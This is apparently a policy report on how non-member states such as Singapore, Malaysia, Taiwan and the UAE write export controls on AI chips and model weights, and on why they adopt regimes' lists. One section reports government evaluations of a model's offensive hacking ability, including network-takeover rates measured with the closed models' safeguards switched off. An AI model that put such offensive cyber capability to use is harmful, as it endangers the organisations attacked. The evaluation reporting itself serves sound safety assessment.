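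Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers electronic transmission, so a company needs a permit to email listed technology abroad, just as it would to ship it. But Singapore's control list follows the international ones, and Wassenaar's has no entry for general-purpose weights. A company in Singapore could therefore train a closed model with more than 10^26 operations and sell its weights abroad without a permit, unless the catch-all control applied.

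Singapore's catch-all control covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that can deliver them. A seller would need a permit if it knew that the buyer wanted the model's help in making a nerve agent, but the catch-all would not apply if the buyer were a foreign intelligence service that wanted to break into banks. The American catch-all behind the June letter was written to cover military intelligence services, and Singapore would need a broader provision to match it.

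Singapore therefore already has the power to control electronic transfers, but its control list has no entry for weights. It could add one without waiting for a regime. The entry would not cover a foreign customer who uses the model through an API, because the weights stay in Singapore. To control that use, the government would need a rule on services, as it would for rented chips.

### Are weight controls useful when people can download open models?

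The strongest objection to these controls is that capable models are already free to download. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under a licence that allows almost any use. Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard in July, ahead of Fable 5. According to National Law Review, Chinese models accounted for about 61 percent of the text processed through OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to different models. Gomes argues that a single jurisdiction is unlikely to stop the spread of weights that anyone can copy, and that restrictions may push users towards places with less oversight.

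His argument is persuasive for published weights. It is much weaker as a reason for governments to ignore the weights of a closed model, which may exist in only a few data centres. The value of controlling a closed model's weights depends on how far the model is ahead of open ones.

In 2026 Chinese models trailed the leading models by a matter of months overall. In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the leading models. In July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. National Law Review, which reports both estimates, suggests that Kimi K3 may have narrowed the gap further.

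A lead of a few months can still make a large difference on the hardest tasks. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability together in July, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining full control of a program through a known flaw (41 tasks) | 0 | About 20 |
| Average progress through a simulated company network (32 steps) | 17 | 28.5 |
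| Complete takeovers of that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The evaluators estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber score from the 41-task benchmark alone, so that score is uncertain. They also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which makes the comparison unfair to Kimi K3 for judging what an ordinary customer can do. The comparison is much fairer for judging controls on weights, because someone who steals the weights doesn't have to keep the developer's safeguards.

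A delay of six or eight months is useful mainly if software companies use a closed model to find and repair flaws before an equally capable open model appears. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that leading models already find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Even if they are right, the delay would spare some targets for a while. But Kimi K3's one complete takeover shows that a control on closed weights would not prevent this kind of attack for long.

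The case for a common control is thus reasonable but narrow, and it is stronger for some non-members than for others. Many of their own models are built from published ones. The UAE's K2 Think is based on Alibaba's Qwen, and so is a recent version of Singapore's SEA-LION, according to National Law Review. A copy of 4E091 might cover neither, because 4E091 excludes models built from published weights. It would matter more for a country whose data centres hold the weights of the best American models. If that country has no control on weights, its own export law does not stop anyone from sending them to another country.

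A non-member could start with conditions on data centres. The US licensing policy of January 2026 for chip exports to China required cloud companies that received the chips to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. A host government could require a similar promise in its data centre permits and extend it to any closed weights stored there. For everyone else in its territory, it could adopt the 10^26 threshold and the exclusions for published models. It would then have to track new open models, because each release larger than the previous ones would reduce the number of closed models that the control covers.

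## How does a non-member turn a regime's list into its own law?

Singapore and Malaysia have copied control lists whose text is largely the same, but an AI server that can leave Singapore without a permit may need one to leave Malaysia because the two countries have built different laws around their lists.

Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, identifies three assumptions behind any export control system: a government can define the items it wants to control, it knows whom it wants to keep them from, and it can actually control them. The list defines the items, licensing screens the buyers, and compliance measures control the shipments. A regime offers non-members a ready-made list and some licensing guidelines, but each non-member has to write the remaining licensing rules and the compliance measures itself.

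### The statute and the list

A statute normally contains the parts of the system that seldom change. It requires exporters to get a permit for anything on the list, names the authority that issues permits, sets the penalties, and lets a minister issue the list as a separate order. The minister can then change a technical threshold without going back to parliament.

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act took effect on 1 January 2003, according to Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview*. Singapore Customs is the licensing authority. The control list is in a separate Strategic Goods (Control) Order, and KPMG (2025) reports that the trade minister issued the 2025 version on 30 September that year.

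Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 has applied since 1 January 2011. Section 7 lets the minister set the list by order, and a column in the list names the authority responsible for each item. For chip design software, that authority is the Strategic Trade Controller, an official in the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI).

The minister also needs a source to copy from. The four regimes publish separate lists, but the EU combines their dual-use items in its own list, Annex I, according to Singapore Customs' *Changes to the Strategic Goods Control Legislations* (2025). Singapore uses Wassenaar's munitions list for military items and Annex I for dual-use ones, so its officials don't have to merge the four regimes' dual-use items themselves.

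The choice between the Wassenaar list and the EU list mattered little for AI chips until 2025, when the EU added chip entries that Wassenaar had not adopted. Singapore's 2025 Order follows the EU's 2024 list and therefore has no entry for AI chips. If a later Order followed the EU's 2025 list in full, Singapore would begin to control the most powerful AI chips through what looks like a routine update. To avoid this, the minister would have to remove the entry.

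Officials then have to turn the source into domestic legal text, which Malaysia does entry by entry. The Federal Government Gazette's *Strategic Trade (Strategic Items) (Amendment) Order 2025* (2025) amends the Malay text of the original 2010 order over dozens of pages. Most of the changes only clarify which entry a technical definition applies to. A few add new controls, including one on software for designing chips with advanced gate-all-around transistors and one on blank masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which chipmakers use to print very fine circuits. The amended computer and electronics categories still had no entry for finished AI chips.

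Copied text can also produce odd results. The Malaysian list exempts certain inertial navigation equipment if the civil aviation authority of an EU or Wassenaar country has certified it for civil aircraft. Malaysia belongs to neither group, so a certificate from its own aviation authority doesn't qualify. The technical note on deactivated firearms likewise relies on procedures defined by authorities in EU or Wassenaar countries.

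### Automatic reference or a domestic list

A government can avoid this copying if its law refers to another jurisdiction's list "as amended from time to time". Every change to the foreign list then takes effect at home automatically.

Cyprus has a similar arrangement through its EU membership. It is the only EU country outside Wassenaar, but Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues explain in *The export control regimes* that EU law binds member states even to the controls of regimes they have not joined. When the EU added AI chips to Annex I, the entry applied in Cyprus without a Cypriot order. Cyprus takes part in EU decisions, whereas a country such as Malaysia would have no say in them if it tied its law to Annex I.

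If Malaysia had passed a law in 2024 that automatically adopted changes to the EU's control list, the EU's chip entries of 2025 and 2026 would have become Malaysian law on the day they took effect in Europe, even if the Malaysian government had not considered their effect on the country's data centres. Malaysian traders would also have had to follow the EU's official journal to know what their own law prohibited. If the EU later dropped an entry, Malaysia would lose that control too, even if it still wanted it.

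A domestic list leaves these decisions with the national government, but officials have to find time to update it. Malaysia has considered a faster procedure. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia* describes a proposal to let the authorities update the list by announcement, without a ministerial order in the official gazette. MITI's *Regulatory Updates* (2025), a November presentation, gave 2026 as the year the amended Act would take effect but said the date was still undecided.

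The existing Act already has a faster route for urgent cases. Under Section 12, Malaysia's Controller can issue a directive naming items that are not on the list but may contribute to a "restricted activity", which broadly means work on weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that deliver them. The directive can apply at once. MITI (2025) lists several examples, including a December 2024 directive on ball bearings, which have many ordinary uses but are also useful in weapons programmes. Anyone who knows or suspects that ball bearings are going to a restricted activity must notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting them. The Controller issued a second directive, for AI chips, in July 2025 and a third, for nuclear and missile-related items, in August.

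Directives let the government act quickly but can leave traders little time to prepare. Malaysia published its 2025 list amendment a month before enforcing it, so that companies could check their products and re-register those whose codes had changed. The AI chip directive took effect on the day the Controller issued it, and MITI held its online briefing on it four weeks later.

A government could combine the two techniques by keeping a domestic list, committing to review each foreign revision within a fixed number of months, and using directives for urgent changes. It would still have to decide whether to adopt each revision, but an overworked ministry could no longer leave one unreviewed for years.

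### How long one revision takes to arrive

In December 2022, Wassenaar members announced new controls on rim-driven motors for submarine propulsion and a change to the controls on high-performance computers, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement Secretariat. Singapore and Malaysia later added both changes to their lists, so the dates can be compared directly.

| Step | Date | Months since the Wassenaar announcement |
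|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar announces the changes | December 2022 | 0 |
| Singapore's list takes effect | 1 October 2024 | 22 |
| Malaysia's list takes effect | 2 June 2025 | 30 |

Singapore's delay came partly from using the EU list as its source. Singapore Customs' *Changes to the Strategic Goods Control List* (2024) explains that Wassenaar's changes first had to enter the EU list, and that Singapore then copied the EU's 2023 edition. A government could skip the European stage by copying directly from Wassenaar, but it would have to combine the other regimes' lists itself.

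Singapore's own share of the delay is fairly predictable. The EU's 2016, 2017, 2021, 2023 and 2024 lists each took effect there eight to eleven months after the end of the year in the list's title. Singapore applied the 2016 list from 1 September 2017, according to WorldECR's *Singapore to update its strategic goods control list*, and the 2017 list from 1 November 2018, according to WorldECR's *Singapore Customs updates Strategic Goods Control List* (2018). The 2021 list followed on 1 October 2022, according to WorldECR's *Changes to Singapore Strategic Control List to come into effect in October* (2022), and the 2024 list on 1 December 2025.

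Malaysia updates its list less often. It brought in new editions on 1 August 2023 and 2 June 2025, 22 months apart. A foreign revision that comes just too late for one edition may therefore not reach Malaysia's list for nearly two years.

A country that updates its list late can end up with stricter controls on some items. The computer revision raised the threshold for certain software and technology from 15 to 24 weighted teraflops, Wassenaar's measure of 64-bit computing performance. In January 2025, Malaysia's list therefore still covered the technology for developing a computer rated at 20 weighted teraflops, while Singapore's no longer did. Singapore's list also had the new entry for rim-driven motors, which Malaysia had not yet added. For eight months, Malaysia was stricter than Singapore on some computer technology and less explicit on submarine motors, although it had not chosen either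 difference.

### What the permit rules cover

Once an item is on the list, both countries control more than direct exports. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Strategic Goods Control Legislation Amended to Update Control List* explains that Singapore's permit requirement also covers transhipment and transit. The regulations have separate schedules for these, so a freight company needs to check them as well as the main list. A company must apply for a permit at least five working days before loading goods for export or transhipment, or before the goods arrive if they are only in transit, according to Singapore Customs' *Scope of Control* (2026).

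Malaysia's Act covers export, transhipment, transit and brokering, as the government reported in the WTO's *Malaysia #6424 (v.3)* (2023). Companies that regularly deal in listed items can get permits that cover several shipments, but only if they have an approved internal compliance programme.

The table compares the two systems as they apply to AI chips.

| | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
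| Source of the permit requirement | Strategic Goods (Control) Act | Strategic Trade Act 2010 |
| Entry for AI chips on the main list | None in the 2025 Order | None in the 2025 list |
| Separate rule for AI chips | None in the control list legislation | Section 12 directive of July 2025 |
| Export, transit and transhipment | Covered | Covered |
| Brokering | Covered for a separate list of items | Covered for items on the main list |
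| Electronic transfer of listed technology | Covered | Covered |
| Catch-all for unlisted items | Weapons of mass destruction and missiles | Weapons of mass destruction and missiles |

Brokering is the weakest part of the controls on AI chips in both Singapore and Malaysia. Singapore's separate brokering list includes only five of the 22 categories of military goods, along with selected dual-use items. Brokers of these items must register at least 14 working days before arranging a deal, according to Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions*. Malaysia requires brokers of all strategic items to register, although the proposal Baker McKenzie describes would limit this to specific military goods.

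An agent in Kuala Lumpur could probably arrange a sale of AI chips from Taiwan to China without a Malaysian permit, unless the deal involved a weapons programme. The chips would never enter Malaysia, and they are not on its main list. MITI's announcement of the AI chip directive mentions export, transit and transhipment but not brokering.

Both laws also apply when someone emails listed technology abroad. For the laws to cover an AI chip's design files, each list would need an entry for the chip and a matching entry for the technology.

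### Israel, Taiwan and the UAE

In Israel, the Ministry of Economy handles dual-use exports for civilian use under a 2006 order, while the Ministry of Defence handles those for military use under the Defense Export Control Law of 2007. Both use the Wassenaar dual-use list, so which ministry an exporter applies to for the same product may depend on the customer. The 2007 law also covers brokering and transfers of know-how in the defence trade.

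Because Israel uses the Wassenaar list, it can adopt a revision without waiting for the EU, but adopting the list does not bring in the EU's AI chip entries. Unless Israel adds such an entry itself, a chip's total processing performance (TPP) does not determine whether the chip needs a permit.

Taiwan controls "strategic high-tech commodities" under its Foreign Trade Act, using a list modelled on the EU's. As in Singapore, the list's coverage of AI chips therefore depends on which EU edition Taiwan has adopted and whether it has added or removed entries.

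Taiwan also has an entity list of foreign companies and organisations. A Taiwanese exporter needs the government's approval to send strategic high-tech commodities to any of them. No regime publishes such a list for outsiders to copy, so Taiwan has to decide which buyers to name. A listed firm may try to order through a new company that is not yet listed. MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* includes a comparable Malaysian order on restricted and prohibited end users.

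An entity list suits AI chips because the same chip can be harmless in one data centre and a concern in another. It lets a government restrict a particular buyer without making every customer apply for a permit. But for a small trading state, publicly naming a large Chinese company is much more visible than adopting a technical threshold.

The UAE's main statute is Federal Decree-Law No. 43 of 2021, on goods subject to non-proliferation. It covers export, re-export, transit, transhipment and brokering, and the Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation issues the permits. Re-export matters most for AI chips because the UAE imports its advanced chips. Whether a chip needs a permit depends on the control list issued under the law. A list that contained only the regimes' entries would have no AI performance threshold.

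### One AI server in two systems

Suppose a trader wants to sell a server to a cloud company in China that plans to run a chatbot on it. The server has eight chips, each with an adjusted peak performance (APP) of 0.9 weighted teraflops and a total processing performance (TPP) of 16,000. It has no encryption functions that the lists cover, and the trader knows of no link between the buyer and any weapons programme.

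The whole server has an APP of 7.2, far below the 24 at which the lists begin to cover certain computer technology. The threshold for computers themselves is even higher. But each chip's TPP is more than three times the main US threshold of 4,800.

In Singapore, the trader compares the server with the 2025 Order and finds no entry that covers it. Singapore Customs offers classification advice to traders who are unsure. The catch-all does not apply either, because a chatbot has nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction. The trader can therefore export the server without a strategic goods permit.

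The trader may still be breaking American law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026, "We do not enforce America's export controls". According to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, he added that Singapore did not want companies to use it to get around those controls, and that its investigation of Megaspeed, a local cloud company, concerned possible breaches of Singapore law. Chambers' *Singapore Customs Circular Highlights Compliance Expectations for Advanced Semiconductors and AI Technologies* reports that Singapore Customs issued a circular on advanced chips in April 2025, amid growing attention to other countries' unilateral controls. The circular did not add an AI chip entry to the control list.

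Singapore can act if the trader lies about the shipment. In February 2025 it charged three people with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, according to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*. They allegedly named Malaysia as the final destination when the servers may have been going elsewhere. A trader who declared China as the destination would not commit that offence.

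In Malaysia, the same trader gets the same result from the main list, since its computer entries come from the same source. But the trader must also check the annex to MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), which has its own category for advanced chips, 3U090, whose number resembles that of the American entry, 3A090. The category covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the trader's chips are well above that at 16,000 each. W.Media's *Malaysia's chip restrictions still stay despite lifting of ban on sales* lists two related categories, 4U090 and 5A002.u, and the directive covers computing platforms as well as separate chips.

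The next step is less certain because descriptions of the duty differ. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* says that an exporter must notify MITI 30 days in advance if it knows or has reason to suspect that the chips may be used for a restricted activity. On that reading, our trader would have nothing to report. But according to the World Trade Organization's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), Malaysia described the measure to the organization as "non-automatic licensing" for exports of advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* also reports that US AI chips need a permit to leave Malaysia.

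A trader cannot tell from the technical thresholds alone whether a permit is necessary, so a cautious one would apply. Under MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025*, officials assess the case and email the applicant their answer.

The directive's legal basis could be a weakness in court. Section 12 is about weapons of mass destruction, and Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) describes the directive's purpose in the same terms. An exporter accused of sending chips to a chatbot company could argue that a chatbot is not a restricted activity. Putting the chips on the main list would avoid this argument, because the permit requirement would then depend on what the chip can do rather than on what the exporter suspected.

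If the trader first sends the server from Singapore to a warehouse in Malaysia, Singapore requires no permit for it under the 2025 Order, and Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips. Malaysia's directive applies only when the server leaves for China. The trader would avoid the Malaysian check by shipping the server to China straight from Singapore.

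## Why do non-members adopt controls they did not write?

Governments outside the regimes copy some controls because international law requires them to have controls, and others for reasons such as keeping access to technology or avoiding American tariffs. Since 2004, every UN member has had a legal duty to control goods that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Malaysia had no such duty for AI chips when it issued its directive in July 2025.

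### Six explanations

More than one explanation can be true of the same government, but each leads to different expectations about what the government will control and when.

| Explanation | What the government would do if it were right |
|---|---|
| Legal duty | Control goods related to weapons of mass destruction, soon after the duty arises |
| Access to technology | Control the technology it wants to import, and expect easier licences in return |
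| Pressure from a large supplier | Act after a demand or threat, follow the supplier's list, and lose interest when the pressure ends |
| Preparation for membership | Copy a regime's whole list, update it regularly and apply to join |
| Reputation as a trading hub | Concentrate on transit and false declarations, especially after a scandal |
| Its own security | Choose items and buyers with its own enemies in mind, without waiting for a request |

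The UN duty cannot explain why Singapore passed its Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which took effect in January 2003, more than a year before the duty existed. Singapore has copied the regimes' lists for over two decades without joining any of them, so it was probably not preparing for membership, unless the members turned down an application in confidence. Protecting its reputation as a port is a more plausible motive. The membership explanation fits India, which has joined three regimes, much better.

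Taiwan decides for itself which foreign companies go on its entity list, which fits the security explanation. But a government that fears its neighbour may also want American protection, which would give it a second reason to restrict the same buyer.

### The duty under Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind every member state. The Council was mainly worried that terrorists and smugglers would obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution requires each state to have effective controls on the export and transshipment of these weapons, the means of delivering them, and related materials. The controls must also cover transit, re-export, end users, and services such as financing and transport, and each state must penalize violations.

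The resolution is less strict about control lists. The Council called on states to develop them "when necessary" but did not tell them which list to copy, though the resolution's definition of related materials refers to items covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements". A small ministry without nuclear engineers or virologists could take years to write its own list, so copying the regimes' published lists is the easiest way to comply.

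The duty is much weaker for AI chips. The resolution gives a ministry a reason to stop a trader's chip sale if it learns that the buyer is a foreign missile laboratory, but not if the buyer is a chatbot company. The catch-all controls in Singapore and Malaysia have the same limit.

The duty is also weakly enforced. The Council's 1540 Committee collects reports from states and helps arrange assistance for those that ask, but it does not punish states that have no controls.

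Malaysia shows how slowly a government can respond. In October 2003 inspectors found centrifuge parts for Libya's nuclear programme on a German-owned ship. A Malaysian company had made them for the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The Security Council created the legal duty six months later, but Malaysia's lower house did not pass the Strategic Trade Bill until April 2010, shortly before Prime Minister Najib Razak went to Washington for a nuclear security summit. The Act took effect in January 2011.

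The legal duty, the damage to Malaysia's reputation and American pressure could each explain why Malaysia eventually passed a law. The summit better explains why it did so in 2010, since the duty and the scandal were already six years old. But the timing doesn't prove that the visit caused the vote.

### Laws and trade figures

Researchers can also look for compliance in countries' exports. *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences*, a study of dual-use trade, argues that countries outside a dispute will export fewer dual-use goods to states under US sanctions, even if their other trade doesn't change, because their governments do not want to appear to be directly thwarting American policy.

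The study describes two ways this could happen. Leaders may enforce their export controls more strictly, or companies may decide that the sales have become too risky and expensive. Suppose a Malaysian trader turns down a buyer in a sanctioned country because it fears losing its American suppliers. Malaysia's dual-use exports fall, even though the government has not adopted or enforced anything.

Trade figures alone therefore cannot show that a government has adopted a control. A count of export control laws is not enough either, because a country can pass a law and never enforce it. To separate the explanations, a researcher would need to know the date of each law, the number of licences refused, the volume of trade, and what the supplier had offered or threatened at the time.

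### Adoption by trade agreement

Recent American trade agreements explicitly exchange tariff terms for alignment with US export controls. The United States and Malaysia signed one on 26 October 2025, and MITI's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)* reproduces the text. Under Article 5.2, Malaysia must "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". It must also ensure that its companies do not "backfill" these controls, which means selling to customers that American companies may no longer supply. In return, the United States committed to keep its "reciprocal" tariff on Malaysian goods at 19 percent and to exempt some products from it.

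Malaysia's export control promise requires far more than copying a regime's list. To keep it in full, Malaysia would need to require licences based on a chip's performance, regardless of the buyer's intended use. Its current AI chip directive arguably covers only weapons-related uses. Since November 2026, it would also need a rule on chips that data centres rent to Chinese companies.

"In force" could mean the American controls of October 2025 or whatever controls exist at a given time. The American entry for model weights, 4E091, was still in the regulations but unenforced when the two governments signed, so a Malaysian lawyer could reasonably have argued either way about whether Malaysia had to copy it.

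Cambodia signed a similar agreement in Kuala Lumpur on the same day but made a weaker promise. It must align with relevant American controls "on a case-by-case basis, based on requests from the United States", according to the text in the World Trade Institute's *Cambodia*. Cambodia can therefore wait for an American request before it follows a new chip control. Its duty to prevent backfilling is the same as Malaysia's, and both countries promised to cooperate in restricting their nationals' dealings with companies on the US Entity List. JD Supra's *Trump Administration strikes trade agreements with four Southeast Asian countries* reports that Vietnam and Thailand agreed to cooperate in similar areas.

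Both texts allow the United States to consider cooperation when it administers its own export controls, but neither requires it to. Mondaq reports that the State Department removed Cambodia from its list of arms-embargoed countries on 7 November 2025, twelve days after the signing.

Taiwan signed its reciprocal trade agreement with the United States on 12 February 2026. Diamond (2026), in *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, quotes a clause on new measures against the diversion of advanced chips and computing items. The agreement also provides for alignment with the US foreign direct product rule, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). That rule matters more for Taiwan than for most places because Taiwanese factories make so many of the chips it covers.

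### Promises that are not yet law

Malaysia's agreement with the United States was still not in force in late November 2026. It takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. Before they had exchanged these notices, the US Supreme Court ruled against the reciprocal tariffs, which removed much of Malaysia's reason to ratify. The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) reports that trade between the two countries still grew by 10.1 percent in the first four months of 2026, so the delay did no obvious immediate harm.

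The US government then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices. It imposed a 10 percent tariff on Malaysia in July over forced labour. On 25 November it proposed tariffs of 18 to 25 percent over excess manufacturing capacity, with the final rate due in early 2027, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%*. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* reports that American officials may choose a rate of up to 25 percent if they find Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, demanded the agreed ceiling, saying "You promised us a 19% tariff rate", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*.

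Both governments were thus bargaining over an agreement that did not yet bind either. Taiwan's agreement had stalled for a similar reason. Its premier, Cho Jung-tai, told legislators in early October that he would submit it for approval only once the American tariff investigation was settled and Taiwan's benefits were certain, according to UDN's *美車零關稅還要過兩關 卓揆談台美ART*. Cambodia's agreement takes effect once both governments report that they have completed their internal procedures.

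The Malaysian case supports the view that governments align in response to pressure, since Malaysia's promise stalled after the tariffs behind it fell. But it doesn't fully separate pressure from reward, because an offer to keep a tariff at 19 percent is a benefit compared with a higher tariff and a cost compared with none.

The agreement also does not explain the AI chip directive, which Malaysia issued three months before signing. The United States had announced its reciprocal tariffs in April 2025, so Malaysia may have acted partly to improve its position in the talks. But the directive stayed in place after the Supreme Court's ruling, when a purely tactical measure would have lost much of its value. A government may keep a control because repealing it would attract attention, even after the original reason for it has weakened.

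### Adoption under threat

A US bill on chipmaking machines would replace the bargain with a deadline. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the Senate version of the U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* with one other Republican and two Democrats. House members introduced their own version in the same month, April 2026.

Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes two kinds of restriction. One is a ban on exporting certain equipment to anywhere in China. The equipment includes deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon through a thin layer of water. An amendment removed a similar countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools. The other restriction would block new equipment, servicing and technical support for five Chinese companies, which CNAS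 (2026), a Washington think tank, identifies as SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC.

A U.S. bill would give allies 150 days to adopt controls equivalent to American ones. If they did not, the United States would expand its foreign direct product rule to cover their chipmaking tools. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, names the Netherlands and Japan as the supplier countries that have not fully matched American restrictions. It says Chinese chipmakers have bought hundreds of older machines from allied suppliers and used them to make advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes.

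Both countries belong to Wassenaar, so membership would not protect them from this kind of pressure. Suppose a Japanese company makes a lithography machine that contains American technology. If Japan adopts the controls within 150 days, Japanese officials decide whether the company may ship it; otherwise, the company needs permission from the US government. The Japanese government might therefore prefer to adopt a control it dislikes so that it keeps the licensing decision.

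The threat depends on that American technology. The more American parts a manufacturer replaced in its machines, the less the threat would matter to its government. But replacing them could take years, and the deadline is about five months.

Even a willing government might miss the deadline, since Singapore and Malaysia each needed well over a year to adopt one set of Wassenaar changes. To meet it, such a government would need an emergency power like Malaysia's Section 12, but not limited to weapons of mass destruction. According to its text, the House bill would also require American agencies to identify "chokepoints" within 60 days of enactment and every year after that, so allies might have to repeat the process.

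ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed the bill by mid-2026 and that the Senate version had gone to the Banking Committee. It also points out that the Act would make the controls much harder to change than the current ones, which an administration can revise as it likes. A government deciding whether to copy the controls would then run less risk of passing a law to match an American rule and seeing the United States relax that rule a few months later.

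### The objection that outsiders have no vote

Critics of the regimes argue that a group of supplier states decides which technology everyone else may buy. Wassenaar has 42 members, so about 150 UN members have no vote on its lists. Many of these are developing countries that need imported equipment to build their industries. In the nuclear field, critics can also cite Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives parties to the treaty the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. A country that has given up nuclear weapons under the treaty can fairly ask why a supplier group should restrict its access to civilian equipment.

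The regimes reply that their controls do not restrict ordinary civilian trade. Wassenaar's founding document includes a commitment not to impede "bona fide civil transactions". The MTCR's guidelines give a similar assurance about national space programmes that could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. A listed item needs a licence, but members can still approve the sale. Suppliers may also sell more freely to a country if they trust it not to pass the goods on. Since the regimes are not based on treaties, no outsider has to copy their lists.

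UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges every state to have export controls, and for many the regimes' lists are the only practical place to start. During the Council's debate in 2004, India objected that the Council was taking on the role of a legislature. The regimes' assurance that their controls do not impede civilian trade is hard for outsiders to check, because members share their licence refusals only with each other. A developing country cannot tell whether exports to its hospitals and universities are refused more often than exports to those of a member.

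A non-member that adopts American chip controls cannot say that it is following a neutral international standard, because the controls apply to commercial products and single out China and other named countries. Yin (2025) warns in *Malaysia’s Trump Tariff Deal Part II* that the agreement with the United States could reduce Malaysia's freedom to set its own policies, including industrial policy.

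The political argument in Malaysia centred on Article 5.1, which requires Malaysia to match certain American import restrictions. Azmin Ali, a former trade minister now in opposition, called it the "most damaging clause" and said it would force Malaysia to side with Washington. Zafrul Aziz, the trade minister at the time, replied that Malaysia would act only on shared concerns, after discussion and under its own laws, according to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*. MITI makes the same case in its published FAQ and adds that Malaysia did not need to amend any laws to sign.

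Zafrul's defence works better for import restrictions than for export controls. Article 5.1, which covers import restrictions, refers to a shared concern and allows the two governments to agree on a timeline. Article 5.2, which commits Malaysia to align with American export controls, has neither condition. Its only qualification is that Malaysia act through its domestic regulatory process, which affects how Malaysia adopts a control but doesn't clearly let it refuse one. Malaysia could still end the agreement with 180 days' notice, at the risk of higher tariffs.

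A government that copied the EU's chip entries instead of the American ones could avoid naming China, but it would not fulfill a promise to align with every American control.

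## What have non-members received from the older regimes?

Non-members that follow the older regimes' rules have received little from the regimes beyond briefings and technical help. More valuable benefits, such as exports without individual licences and protection from sanctions, come from individual governments. They have given some of these benefits to states that belong to no regime and withheld some from states that belong to all four.

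### What the regimes give adherents

A regime's members vote on its lists, meet each other's technical and enforcement experts, and receive notices of exports that other members have refused. NSG members agreed in 1992 to exchange these denial notices for dual-use items. They also agreed to consult the member that had refused a transfer before approving it themselves, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which reproduces the group's description of itself.

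The regimes cannot grant export licences, which only national governments issue. The NSG takes no collective decisions on licence applications, and its guidelines for nuclear goods require the same assurances from members and non-members. The MTCR says that membership gives no entitlement to another member's technology. The European Leadership Network calls it a common misperception that the NSG's guidelines favour members. Officials may still favour members in practice. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) reports that supplier states take a buyer country's membership into account when they assess applications.

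In 2005 the NSG's members made effective export controls in the recipient country a criterion for supplying nuclear goods and a factor to consider for dual-use ones. A non-member with a working control system therefore has a better case for a licence, whether or not it has declared adherence.

The table shows what each regime offers adherents.

| Regime | Adherents | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
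| NSG | Israel (2004), India, Pakistan and Namibia (2016), Jordan (2017), UAE (2022) | Updates on the guidelines and lists |
| MTCR | Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Latvia | Briefings on list changes, meetings with the chair, some presentations on licensing and enforcement |
| Australia Group | Kazakhstan (2015), possibly others | Briefings on list changes, invitations to dialogues, contact with the chair, help with implementation |
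| Wassenaar | No adherence procedure | Nothing as adherents, though non-members can attend some briefings |

No regime's published terms offer adherents a vote or copies of denial notices. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Adherence* page says that a declaration brings "no rights or privileges". The Australia Group publicly promises adherents only "a broader range of information", and Brockmann recommends that it publish a list of the benefits. doc.surf's *Australia Group* says that Albania and Montenegro joined Kazakhstan as adherents in 2025, but it is a copy of an online encyclopedia article and so a weak source.

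Countries that have not declared adherence can get much of the same help. The Australia Group says that it engages with about 50 non-members a year, partly through Australian diplomats' briefings on list changes. China, Pakistan and the UAE are not MTCR adherents, but all three attended the regime's technical outreach meeting in June 2023, according to the 1540 Committee's *Information Note* (2023). Brockmann and colleagues count five MTCR outreach visits to Pakistan between 2012 and 2022, compared with three to Kazakhstan.

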